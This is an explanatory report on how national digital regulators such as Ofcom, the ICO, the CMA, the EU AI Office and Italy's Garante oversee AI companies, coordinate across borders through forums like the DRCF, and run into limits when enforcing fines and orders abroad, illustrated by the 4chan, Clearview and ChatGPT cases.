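# Digital regulators and AI: how national agencies coordinate across borders and where their authority ends

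## What digital regulators are and how far their powers reach

A digital regulator is a public agency with legal powers over data, online services, communications, digital markets or AI. Most countries have several. A legislature creates each one by statute, assigns it a subject such as personal data or illegal content on social media, and lists the orders it may give and the fines it may impose. That statute is national law, or EU law for the 27 member states, but the companies a regulator supervises are often based elsewhere. Ofcom, Britain's communications and online safety regulator, says in *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) that it regulates more than 100,000 companies, many of them based entirely outside the UK.

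AI widens this gap. Companies in a few countries build the frontier models, the most capable of their time, but people in nearly every country use them. A regulator in Rome or Brasília that objects to a chatbot's behaviour will usually be dealing with a company in California or China.

### The kinds of agency

Data protection authorities enforce the law on personal data, which is information about identifiable people. AI concerns them because developers gather much of their training data from the web and users type personal details into chatbots. Online safety regulators enforce online services' duties to deal with illegal or harmful content. Competition authorities police mergers and the conduct of powerful firms. According to *Regulatory convergence grows across sectors and borders*, a survey by the law firm Freshfields, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has had tailor-made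 powers since January 2025 over large digital companies with entrenched market power. Under the EU's AI Act, national regulators police most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

Export-control bureaus license the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreign destinations and persons. They do this for reasons of national security and foreign policy, not to protect chatbot users. In the United States, this is the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), within the Commerce Department. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Most of them, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have no regulatory power and depend on developers to give them access to their models.

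| Agency | May demand | May order or forbid | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office, ICO (UK data protection) | Documents, answers, audits | Stop using personal data; delete it | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Ofcom (UK online safety) | Documents, answers, data on content moderation | Steps to comply; can ask a court to have a service blocked | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
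| CMA (UK competition) | Documents, answers | Rules of conduct for the large digital firms it designates; can block mergers | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Office (EU general-purpose AI models) | Documents, answers, access to a model for testing | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| BIS (US export control) | Licence applications, records | Any transfer of a controlled item without a licence | Twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum if that is greater; courts can add prison terms |
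| AI Security Institute (UK) | Nothing; developers give access by agreement | Nothing | None |

The fines are an imperfect guide to a regulator's power. Ofcom and the ICO mostly act after a breach, and a company can contest the finding for years while its service carries on. BIS can stop a transfer before it happens by requiring a licence and not granting one.

### Why an agency cannot go beyond its statute

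A regulator that notices a harm can issue an order only if a provision of its statute authorizes the order. A company that thinks the order goes beyond that provision can ask a court to quash it.

The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, covers services where users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Even when a chatbot is covered, much of its output is not regulated. On that reading, Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, and it left any change in its powers to the government and Parliament. The law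 the ICO enforces instead applies wherever somebody processes personal data, so the ICO's own inquiry could cover both the development and the deployment of Grok.

Statutes set how a regulator must act as well as what it can regulate. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, quotes Ofcom's reply to the complaint that it is slow. Ofcom says it has to consult on its policies, base decisions on robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let firms respond. Smith, who writes on internet law, thinks such safeguards are inevitable in any scheme that leaves a regulator to fill in so many of the rules.

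Companies test these limits in court. In February 2026 Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers, with penalties for false responses. Ofcom asked, among other things, how many posts the companies had removed and how many users had seen harmful content. X called its notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and put the cost in millions of pounds. *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the High Court in London dismissed the companies' challenge on 30 October and rejected the argument that the requests were disproportionate. Meta has a second case, which may matter more, about how Ofcom calculates fees and maximum fines from worldwide revenue. Meta argues that Ofcom wrongly gave itself the power to impose penalties that large, according to Law360's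 *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. The court had not ruled on that case by the end of October.

### Weights, remote access and training compute

Disputes over who controls an AI model often involve its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each occupy two terabytes, about the capacity of an ordinary external drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines, alter it and pass it on, and an order to the original developer will not bring the copy back.

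Most users access AI models remotely and never hold the weights. Their text goes to a data centre, where the model runs, and the answer is sent back. The developer can cut off one customer or a whole country at will. Remote access also includes renting computing power, where a customer in one country uses chips that stay in another. Export law fits both arrangements poorly because it developed around things that cross a border.

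Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into making a model. Lawmakers use it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before anybody knows what the finished model can do. The figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, appears in several American rules, among them California's 2025 law on frontier models. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

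Tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut training text. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable estimate for Nvidia's H100, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that general-purpose models above that threshold pose systemic risk and places extra duties on their providers. Both figures are only proxies for a model's ability, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation.

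### Grounds for reaching a foreign company

Extraterritorial reach is the application of a country's law to conduct or companies outside its territory. The conduct or company must have some connection to the country, and legislatures generally choose among three kinds of connection.

An establishment, meaning an office, a subsidiary or staff in the country, is the least controversial basis for a regulator's authority over a company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the use of personal data in the context of an EU establishment's activities, even if the computers are on another continent. A company with an establishment also tends to have a local bank account and people whom officials can serve with papers.

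Having only users or effects in a country is a looser connection, and companies dispute it more. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a facial recognition database from images of people copied from websites and social media. It had no establishment in the UK or the EU, so the ICO based its jurisdiction on the monitoring of people in the UK, as Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI the First-tier Tribunal decision provides a clearer view* explains. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and told it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview appealed, and the First-tier Tribunal held that its activities were outside the scope of UK data protection law because its customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It accepted three of the ICO's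 four grounds, found that Clearview's activity did relate to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and sent the case back for a decision on the merits. Two months later it gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal, so the ICO's jurisdiction was still in dispute three and a half years after the fine.

Ofcom makes the same type of claim over 4chan, an American discussion forum. As Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* summarises it, the claim rests on 4chan's 1.4 million monthly UK users, a figure the forum itself gives to advertisers.

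Export law bases a country's authority on an item's origin in that country. American controls still apply to many American products after they leave the United States, and they extend to some foreign products made with American technology. A trader in Malaysia with no American office or customers may need a licence from BIS to resell advanced American chips to a buyer in China. The controls can also apply inside the United States, where releasing technology to a foreign national may count as an export. Any country with internet users can claim authority based on effects on those users, but authority based on origin is useful only to the few countries that make what everybody else wants, which in AI means above all the United States.

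### Making a rule, investigating a breach and enforcing an order abroad

International law treats making rules, applying them to a case and enforcing them as separate powers. A country may make rules for conduct abroad that has a sufficient link to it, and its agency may write to a foreign company, weigh the evidence and find a breach. But its officials may not seize property or compel anyone on another state's territory without that state's consent.

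Ofcom has managed the first two steps against 4chan but not the third. In 2025 it asked the forum for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that eventually totalled £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, including £450,000 for lacking age checks to keep children from pornography. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan*, the forum would face a further £500 a day for up to 60 days if it did not introduce the checks.

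4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington to stop it from applying the Act to them. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2026 because Ofcom, as a foreign government agency engaged in regulation, is immune from it. The judge did not decide whether the fines were enforceable, but noted that Ofcom would most likely need an American court to collect them, and that American courts do not have to enforce foreign penalties. The law allowed the forums to resist enforcement in court, but not to sue Ofcom pre-emptively.

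The following month Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a House of Commons committee that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne (2026) quotes her in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the title claims more than Dawes conceded, since her remark was about collecting fines, not about Ofcom's other measures.

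Ofcom, though, has collected little of the money it has imposed in fines. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, counts 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of that amount. These are hard cases, because Ofcom began with small, risky services that are mostly overseas. Ofcom can obtain a court judgment and send in bailiffs if a company has assets in Britain. Otherwise it has to trace people and property abroad, sometimes in places where company registers reveal very little, and then hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment.

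Italy has also been unable to enforce a decision against Clearview. Its data protection authority, the Garante, fined the company €20 million and ordered it to delete data collected in Italy. Guido Scorza, a member of the authority, told a conference in 2025 that Clearview had never responded, paid the fine or deleted the data. He blamed the lack of any international convention for enforcing an Italian decision against an American company, according to an article by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Payment can also be slow when a company has an establishment in the regulator's country. The same article cites an Irish newspaper's finding that Ireland's authority had collected only a small fraction of the fines it imposed over five years. Companies there can delay payment by going to court.

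Ofcom can still act within the UK. In serious cases of continuing breach, it can ask a court for "business disruption measures", which could, for example, require internet providers to block a site in the UK. It cannot seek them for an unpaid fine alone, a restriction that Griffiths suggests Parliament might lift. Neither Ofcom nor the British courts can close a website worldwide. A block relies on network operators, which are within the regulator's reach, but it also deprives local users of the service. Some will get around it with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

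### An invented example: one chatbot, three countries

Suppose a company in California trains a chatbot, runs it on rented servers in Ireland and sells it only to people in Brazil. The company has no office outside the United States.

American agencies can claim jurisdiction over the company because it is established in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, could act if the company deceived its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also claim jurisdiction because the model weights originate in the United States. When the company copies them to a server in Dublin, it exports an American item, and BIS can require a licence for that.

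Ireland has a weak claim over the Californian company, because renting servers there does not by itself give the company an establishment in the EU under the GDPR. The Irish Data Protection Commission can enforce the local hosting firm's own duties, such as keeping the data secure. It could pursue the Californian company directly if the company opened a Dublin office that took part in the business. The AI Office has no evident claim while nobody offers the chatbot in the EU, because the AI Act focuses on what reaches the EU market.

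Brazil's data protection authority has jurisdiction over the company because the company serves people in Brazil, wherever it or its servers are. The authority can order the company to stop using those people's data and fine it up to 2 per cent of its Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per breach. But the company has no assets in Brazil to seize, so the agency with the most direct interest in these users is the least able to enforce its decisions against the company. BIS could interrupt their service by refusing a licence for the copy in Dublin, even for reasons unrelated to Brazil.

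### Forms of coordination

An agency in Brazil's position has good reason to work with one that is closer to the company. The least formal way is for officials to talk by telephone or at meetings, which requires no special law as long as they share only public facts and general views.

A regulator that has compelled a company to hand over confidential evidence, such as trade secrets or test results, usually may not share it freely. In Britain, an ICO official who does so without lawful authority commits a crime. The regulator therefore needs a legal gateway, which is a provision that permits disclosure to particular recipients for particular purposes. Britain's Online Safety Act contains one for overseas regulators that ministers have listed. In the United States, the SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows the FTC to share evidence with foreign agencies that agree to keep it confidential. Without a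 gateway, a regulator can still share evidence if the company consents, as firms often do when several authorities are reviewing the same merger.

A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement in which two agencies set out whom to contact, when to warn each other of a case and how to handle each other's information. It is normally not binding and creates no powers, so agencies that lacked a legal gateway for sharing information still lack one after signing. A joint statement publicly commits agencies to a common reading of their laws, and each needs only its ordinary power to publish guidance. In August 2023 twelve data protection authorities, including the ICO, issued one that told social media companies to protect their users' data from scraping, the automated copying that Clearview had used to build its database. Ignoring such a statement is not itself illegal, but a company that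 does so may be breaking the laws the statement describes.

In a joint investigation, agencies divide the work and pool the evidence, which requires each to have legal authority to share information. Each agency still makes its own decision under its own law. The ICO and its Australian counterpart began a joint investigation of Clearview in 2020. The Australian authority ordered the company to stop collecting Australians' images and destroy those it held, while the ICO issued a similar order and also fined the company.

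Agencies cannot set up the two strongest forms of coordination, a lead authority and a binding joint decision, by agreement among themselves, because both displace duties that a legislature has given to each agency. A lead authority runs a cross-border case on behalf of the others. The GDPR gives that role to the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment. In a binding joint decision, agencies settle a disagreement by a vote that all of them must follow. In EU data protection, the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, takes the vote, and the EU's courts can review the result. Both forms depend on a common statute and a common court. EU members have these, but Britain, Brazil and the United States do not share them with the EU or with one another.

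## Britain's regulator forum and the forums modelled on it

Regulators also need to coordinate within a single country. A British shop that puts an AI assistant on its website may have to satisfy one agency about its customers' data, another about the insurance the assistant sells and a third about refunds. No single authority checks that their requirements are compatible. In 2020 three British agencies set up a forum to do this among themselves, and regulators in Australia, Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands have since formed similar groups.

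### A voluntary forum

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom launched the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020. According to Cramer's *Collaborative Oversight*, an academic essay on such forums, the three had worked together since 2014 in a broader network of British regulators but wanted one devoted to digital matters. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, says it took part as an observer before becoming a full member in April 2021.

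The forum operates under terms of reference that its members agreed, not under an Act of Parliament. It cannot overrule a member, and the powers to open investigations, demand documents and fine companies stay with the four agencies.

The DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) describes a core team of 16, which works with staff from the member agencies. The forum has a chief executive, Kate Jones, and the agency heads take turns as chair. The sixth annual work plan, which the DRCF (2026) released in April, includes research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a "Research Lab" to coordinate the agencies' research. MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026) also reports joint work on online harms, economic growth and smart data schemes, which let customers pass their data from one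 company to another.

Members also work in pairs when their laws have conflicting aims. Google proposed replacing the cookies that let advertisers track people across websites. Less tracking is good for privacy, but it can also leave Google with data that rival advertising firms have lost. The CMA obtained commitments from Google about the plan and worked with the ICO to protect both competition and privacy. In March 2025 the two agencies published a joint view on foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. They said that their laws allow developers to release these models openly or keep them closed.

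### AI agents under four sets of laws

The forum's work on AI agents shows how far this kind of coordination goes. Agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as booking a trip or paying a bill, with little supervision. In October 2025 the DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) invited companies, academics and civil society groups to describe the regulatory problems that agents raised. The forum wanted to know where firms most needed clarity and whether existing rules helped or hindered them. It did not intend to give advice in return, according to FIN's *DRCF calls for views on Agentic AI and regulatory challenges* (2025). The forum also held a webinar and policy sessions, as well as roundtables in London and Edinburgh.

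Specialists from the four agencies then met to consider four possible futures, ranging from weak agents that few people use to capable agents that nearly everybody uses. They looked for places where their powers overlapped or appeared to conflict. The DRCF published the resulting paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, on 31 March 2026.

Its main example is an assistant that a large British retailer offers to its customers. The assistant recommends products, books deliveries, applies loyalty discounts and starts refunds. To do so, it reads customers' purchase histories and deals with couriers, insurers and payment companies. All four agencies could have an interest in it, and each had its own plans for AI agents.

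| Agency | Why the assistant may concern it | Its separate work, as of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Automated decisions with significant effects, such as offering credit, require meaningful human involvement; customers must know how the retailer uses their data | A statutory code on AI and automated decisions |
| FCA | Recommending store credit or insurance may require FCA authorisation and bring a duty to deliver good outcomes for customers | Trials for firms about to deploy AI; a review of how AI could change retail finance |
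| Ofcom | An assistant that searches several websites may count as a search service, with duties to deal with illegal content and content harmful to children | Studies of agents in telecoms and in services under the Online Safety Act |
| CMA | The assistant may block refunds, apply unfair terms or steer customers away from rivals' offers; its activities could amount to collusion with competitors | Guidance on consumer law for businesses that use agents; work on collusion between pricing systems |

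Ofcom's role in the example is the least certain. The forum says that the assistant helps customers with one retailer's catalogue and does not offer general comparisons with other shops. Ofcom's duties would apply only if the assistant started to collect information from other websites, and even then the forum says that coverage depends on the facts of the case. A small change to the product, such as looking up a rival's price when an item is out of stock, could therefore bring it under another regulator.

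The four agencies agreed that existing law applies to AI agents, and that a company remains responsible for complying with it however independently its agent acts. They also favoured clear thresholds at which an agent must ask a human for approval. They did not try to agree on a definition of agentic AI. The forum said the paper does not indicate any member's current or future policy, so companies cannot rely on it as they could on an agency's formal guidance.

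Firms had asked for more than this. In its summary of their comments, the DRCF (2026) reports that agents act faster than companies can review the agents' actions, and that firms wanted the regulators to set common standards for all of a customer's dealings with an agent. They also wanted duties to vary with an agent's autonomy and the risk in each setting. Some suggested permissions that expire when a task ends, so that an agent used to find a mortgage would lose its authority once the customer had one. Small companies in particular found data protection law time-consuming.

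The hardest request was for the regulators to work out together who would be legally responsible under their overlapping laws when an agent makes a mistake. If one company's agent negotiates with another's and both run on a third company's model, several firms may have contributed to the mistake. The DRCF acknowledged the difficulty and warned that companies might struggle to establish who controls personal data once agents have blended several datasets. But it did not set out how to divide responsibility among the companies. It also did not resolve the tension that several respondents saw between the human involvement required by data protection law and the automation that makes agents useful.

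The forum consulted again in the summer, on consumers and AI. A&O Shearman's *UK DRCF call for input on consumer interest and AI* (2026) describes a first phase, with a July deadline, on the risks consumers would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. A second phase, on how to manage those risks, closed on 2 September. The DRCF's *Call for Input* noted that each of the four regulators was leading its own AI agenda.

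### The joint advice service

The forum had come closer to giving companies a single answer in an earlier project, the AI and Digital Hub. The Hub was a government-funded pilot that ran for a year from April 2024. It offered free advice to organisations whose product raised questions for at least two of the four agencies. One agency led the drafting of each response, and every agency involved had to approve it. The advice was informal and non-binding.

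The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the hub received 30 applications, answered nine in full and partly helped with another 11. The others did not meet the entry criteria or went no further for reasons such as the applicant losing touch. The forum had aimed to respond within eight weeks, but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days (about 13 to 24 weeks).

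The pilot cost £1,269,248, or about £63,000 for each organisation it helped. The total includes setting up the service, publicity and an evaluation, so the answers themselves cost less than that average. The hub also published eight anonymised case studies that other companies could learn from. Still, demand was small. The hub received 30 applications in the whole year, most of them from small or very small businesses, although a marketing campaign produced 3.1 million views of its LinkedIn posts.

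Some of the delay came from applicants, who did not always know which laws applied to them and needed help to frame a question. The agencies also contributed, because they had different procedures for approving advice and different views of how much risk to take in putting an answer in writing, and some were still developing guidance on the point in question. The responses covered only issues on which the agencies could give a position. The DRCF admitted that its responses were not yet as fully cohesive as it had aimed for.

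The forum commissioned the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, a consultancy, to evaluate the service using interviews, documents and feedback from those involved. Applicants said that the advice had saved them time and money and helped them understand their duties better. One company made Britain a priority market after receiving it. The regulators said that drafting together had built confidence between them. These are the participants' own accounts, and too few companies took part to show whether the service made products safer or brought them to market sooner.

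The evaluators recommended a modest expansion, with events on particular topics alongside individual advice. The forum began to focus on topics, starting with the consultation on agents, and in September 2025 it received £800,000 to build a "one-stop-shop" library of digital regulation, according to the DRCF's *News & Events*. Kathleen McGrath of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, has suggested a more ambitious approach. IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI* reports that she pointed to the sandboxes required by the EU AI Act, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and saw room for the DRCF to lead experiments that also involve financial, online safety and competition regulators.

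### Forums in other countries

The four foreign forums have the same basic purpose as the British one, but they differ in who belongs to them and how much they publish.

| Forum and starting year | Members' fields | Mandate | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: Digital Regulation Cooperation Platform, 2021 | Competition, data protection, media, financial markets | Coordinate the oversight of digital services | Some documents on members' websites |
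| Ireland: Digital Regulators Group, 2022 | Competition, data protection, communications, media and online safety | Apply digital laws consistently | A report on digital skills; no website |
| Australia: Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), 2022 | Competition, data protection, communications and media, online safety | Share information and align the regulation of digital platforms | Its own website, with publications and news |
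| Canada: Canadian Digital Regulators Forum, 2023 | Competition, privacy, communications, copyright | Share information and good practice on digital markets | An account of its first year's work, on AI |

Membership affects which conflicts a forum can discuss. Only the British and Dutch forums include a financial regulator. Only the Canadian one includes a copyright body, although many disputes about AI training data concern copyright.

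The Netherlands has gone furthest in setting up a permanent body for AI. Since July 2023, eight authorities have met in a chamber for AI and algorithms, where they discuss cases at staff, department-head and board level. The data protection authority hosts the chamber and advises ministries on how to organise AI oversight.

Australia has made its arrangement more formal. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital platform regulators forum's adopted memorandum of understanding* (2026) records that the four members signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026, more than four years after they began to meet. In its priorities for 2026–28, DP-REG promises to improve its members' information-sharing systems and their "authorising environments", which suggests some obstacles to sharing remain.

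France instead wrote its coordination network into a law of May 2024, which gives it a firmer legal basis than the British forum has. But the network's steering group includes the minister for digital affairs and senior officials from several ministries as well as the heads of the regulators, so the government takes part in discussions among agencies that are supposed to be independent of it.

### The evidence on forums

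Academic evidence on these bodies is scarce. Cramer, a doctoral candidate at two Toronto universities, compared the British forum with its four counterparts in 2025 by assessing their published material against theories of governance and regulation. Cramer's essay appears on the website of Canada's communications regulator, which belongs to the Canadian forum.

Cramer found the British forum the most open about its work and the Irish one the least. At the time of the research, none of the five had produced a joint regulation. Cramer also criticised the forums' planning. The Copyright Board of Canada joined the Canadian forum more than a year after it began, and the only memorandum Cramer found among its members covered anti-spam law and did not include the board. Cramer would like forums to publish more, hire specialists, and consult people outside government. Cramer also argues that they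 spend too much effort on AI as a separate subject, and would do better to study the business models of the companies their members already regulate.

A study of public documents cannot establish what the forums achieve, because a phone call between officials may prevent their agencies from contradicting each other and leave no public trace. The DRCF itself says its annual report does not fully capture the cooperation between its members. It is also harsh to judge the forums by their lack of joint regulations when they have no power to make any. Cramer argues that the Canadian forum's reliance on terms of reference limits its capacity for coordinated regulation, but a memorandum would not give it new legal powers either.

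The strongest argument for forums is that regulators can share expertise. The DRCF surveyed 4,000 consumers about generative AI and 750 organisations that develop or use it, and all four agencies could draw on the answers. It estimates that joint AI research "likely saved each regulator £200k". The other promised benefits are consistent advice and fewer contradictory duties. A company might want both when it has to check users' ages. Online safety law may require a service to find out how old its users are, while data protection law requires it to collect no more personal data than it needs. If the company asks Ofcom and the ICO separately, it may get two answers that are hard to reconcile. One of the hub's case studies dealt with age checks, so the forum can help with such problems, but nobody has measured how many contradictions it has removed.

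The forum's main weakness is that nobody has the power to settle disagreements between its members. Any agency can withhold its approval from a joint text, so the easiest way to get agreement is to leave out the disputed point. Parliament could give someone the power to decide, but it would then have to say which of the agencies' legal duties should come first. Membership also doesn't merge the agencies' cases. Ofcom and the ICO investigated X separately over Grok's sexualised images, each under its own law.

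Accountability is also weak because the forum issues no decisions to challenge. A company can challenge an Ofcom decision in court, and MPs can question Ofcom's chief executive about it. But if the forum's private discussions lead four agencies to adopt the same view of AI agents, a company that objects has to wait until one of them applies that view in a decision.

### The international network

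In June 2023 the DRCF launched the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation. The DRCF says the network builds relationships with regulators who want more cooperation within their own countries. At the first meeting, the DRCF hosted the Australian, Dutch and Irish forums, and members described how their arrangements worked. A second meeting, in January 2024, covered responses to AI and how to share information in practice. In November 2024 the network held a workshop with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, on how different digital laws interact. Cramer calls the workshop the network's clearest output.

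The network therefore helps regulators learn how to coordinate within their own countries, but it does not run cross-border cases. Firms in the consultation on agents wanted British requirements to be compatible with the GDPR and the EU AI Act, but the network cannot change either law.

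## Data protection authorities against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Unlike the members of such networks, EU countries share a data protection law and a procedure for deciding cross-border cases together. The procedure applies only if the company has an establishment in the EU. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had none when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. National authorities therefore dealt with each company on their own, and Italy's Garante was the first in Europe to restrict both.

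### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante recounts in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) that it opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press. On 30 March, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until further notice.

The Garante gave four grounds for acting against OpenAI. OpenAI had not told users, or the people whose data it had gathered from the web, what it did with their data. It had no evident legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. ChatGPT made false statements about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. And OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

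The GDPR applied to OpenAI because the company offered a service to people in the EU, whether or not they paid for it. The Garante used its power under Article 58 to limit or ban processing. Its president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure, and the other members ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

The Garante could not itself switch ChatGPT off. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate. The company had good reason to comply, because it was already selling subscriptions in Europe and defying the order could have led to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

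On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, including for training;
- base the training on consent or on its "legitimate interests", and stop relying on its contract with users;
- let users and non-users object to the use of their data, and have false statements about them corrected or, if that was impossible, deleted;
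- ask users in Italy to confirm their age.

The Garante set later deadlines for a public information campaign and an age-verification system. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It had made its privacy policy more visible and given people in the EU a form to refuse the use of their data in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. Italy's temporary order therefore changed the service in other EU countries too. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that such pressure persuaded OpenAI and other AI companies to open European offices, which they would not have done voluntarily. This is hard to prove, because a company with millions of European customers also has commercial reasons to open an office there.

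### How the lead-authority procedure works

Lawyers call the EU's lead-authority system the one-stop shop. A contested case goes through five steps:

1. The authorities identify the company's main establishment, and so the lead authority. The main establishment is usually the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data.
2. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where the case substantially affects residents.
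3. Those authorities have four weeks to raise reasoned objections. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
4. If it rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute. The Board normally has a month to reach a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. After that a simple majority is enough.
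5. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

The other authorities can change the result considerably. In a case about WhatsApp's privacy notices, Ireland's Data Protection Commission proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, the Board told Ireland to reassess the amount, and in September 2021 Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million.

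The procedure is also slow. An EU regulation that applies from April 2027 will generally give the lead authority 12 to 15 months to produce a draft decision, which can be extended for the most complex cases.

National authorities keep some power to act alone. They can handle a case that affects only their own residents, or one that the lead authority declines to take. In an emergency they can impose measures for up to three months. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority and must answer to each national authority separately. OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023, so the Garante did not need Ireland's agreement or an emergency exception.

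### The task force and the fine

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also began to examine ChatGPT. In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set up a task force so they could compare their work, but the task force could not issue a decision against OpenAI. PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) explains that the preliminary views in the EDPB's May 2024 report did not bind the national investigations. The task force thought OpenAI's warnings about unreliable answers were useful but did not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

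OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised that subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment under the GDPR, and other European authorities sent their files to Dublin.

The Garante had notified OpenAI of its charges less than three weeks before the recognition. It sent Ireland the evidence on violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered complete. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before training its models, had an inadequate privacy policy, lacked age checks, and had not run the information campaign it had been ordered to run. The Garante also told the company to pay for a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

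OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome's ordinary court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026). In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a major bank or insurer for the full €15 million. With that guarantee, the Garante would have had little trouble collecting the money if it had won.

### Why the court annulled the fine

Judge Damiana Colla ruled for OpenAI against the Garante on 18 March 2026. She based her ruling on one of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante had no authority to decide the case, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

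The GDPR has no express rule for a company that acquires its first EU establishment partway through a case. Colla therefore relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, requested by the French and Swedish authorities, which advised that a pending case should move to the new lead authority unless a final decision already existed. The opinion is not binding, but Colla treated it as authoritative guidance. She held that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024 but should have transferred all of them to Ireland the following month.

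The Garante argued that the opinion applied only to continuing breaches. The Board had written that the problem arose "mainly" with those, and Colla replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also objected that if jurisdiction depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the agency could act, and that authorities in different countries might each end up with part of the same case.

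Lawyers disagree about what happens to the charges now. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take them over, so that the file "merely changes hands" (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that nobody may be able to punish breaches that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. Ireland's jurisdiction over the company comes from that establishment, and the judge did not explain how it could extend to earlier conduct.

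The GDPR's wording supports Christakis and Monga, since its definition of cross-border processing refers to a company's establishments in the EU. But the Board also wrote in 2019 that a transferred case continues before the new lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority could not decide it. If Ireland fined OpenAI over the launch, the company could raise the point again in an Irish court.

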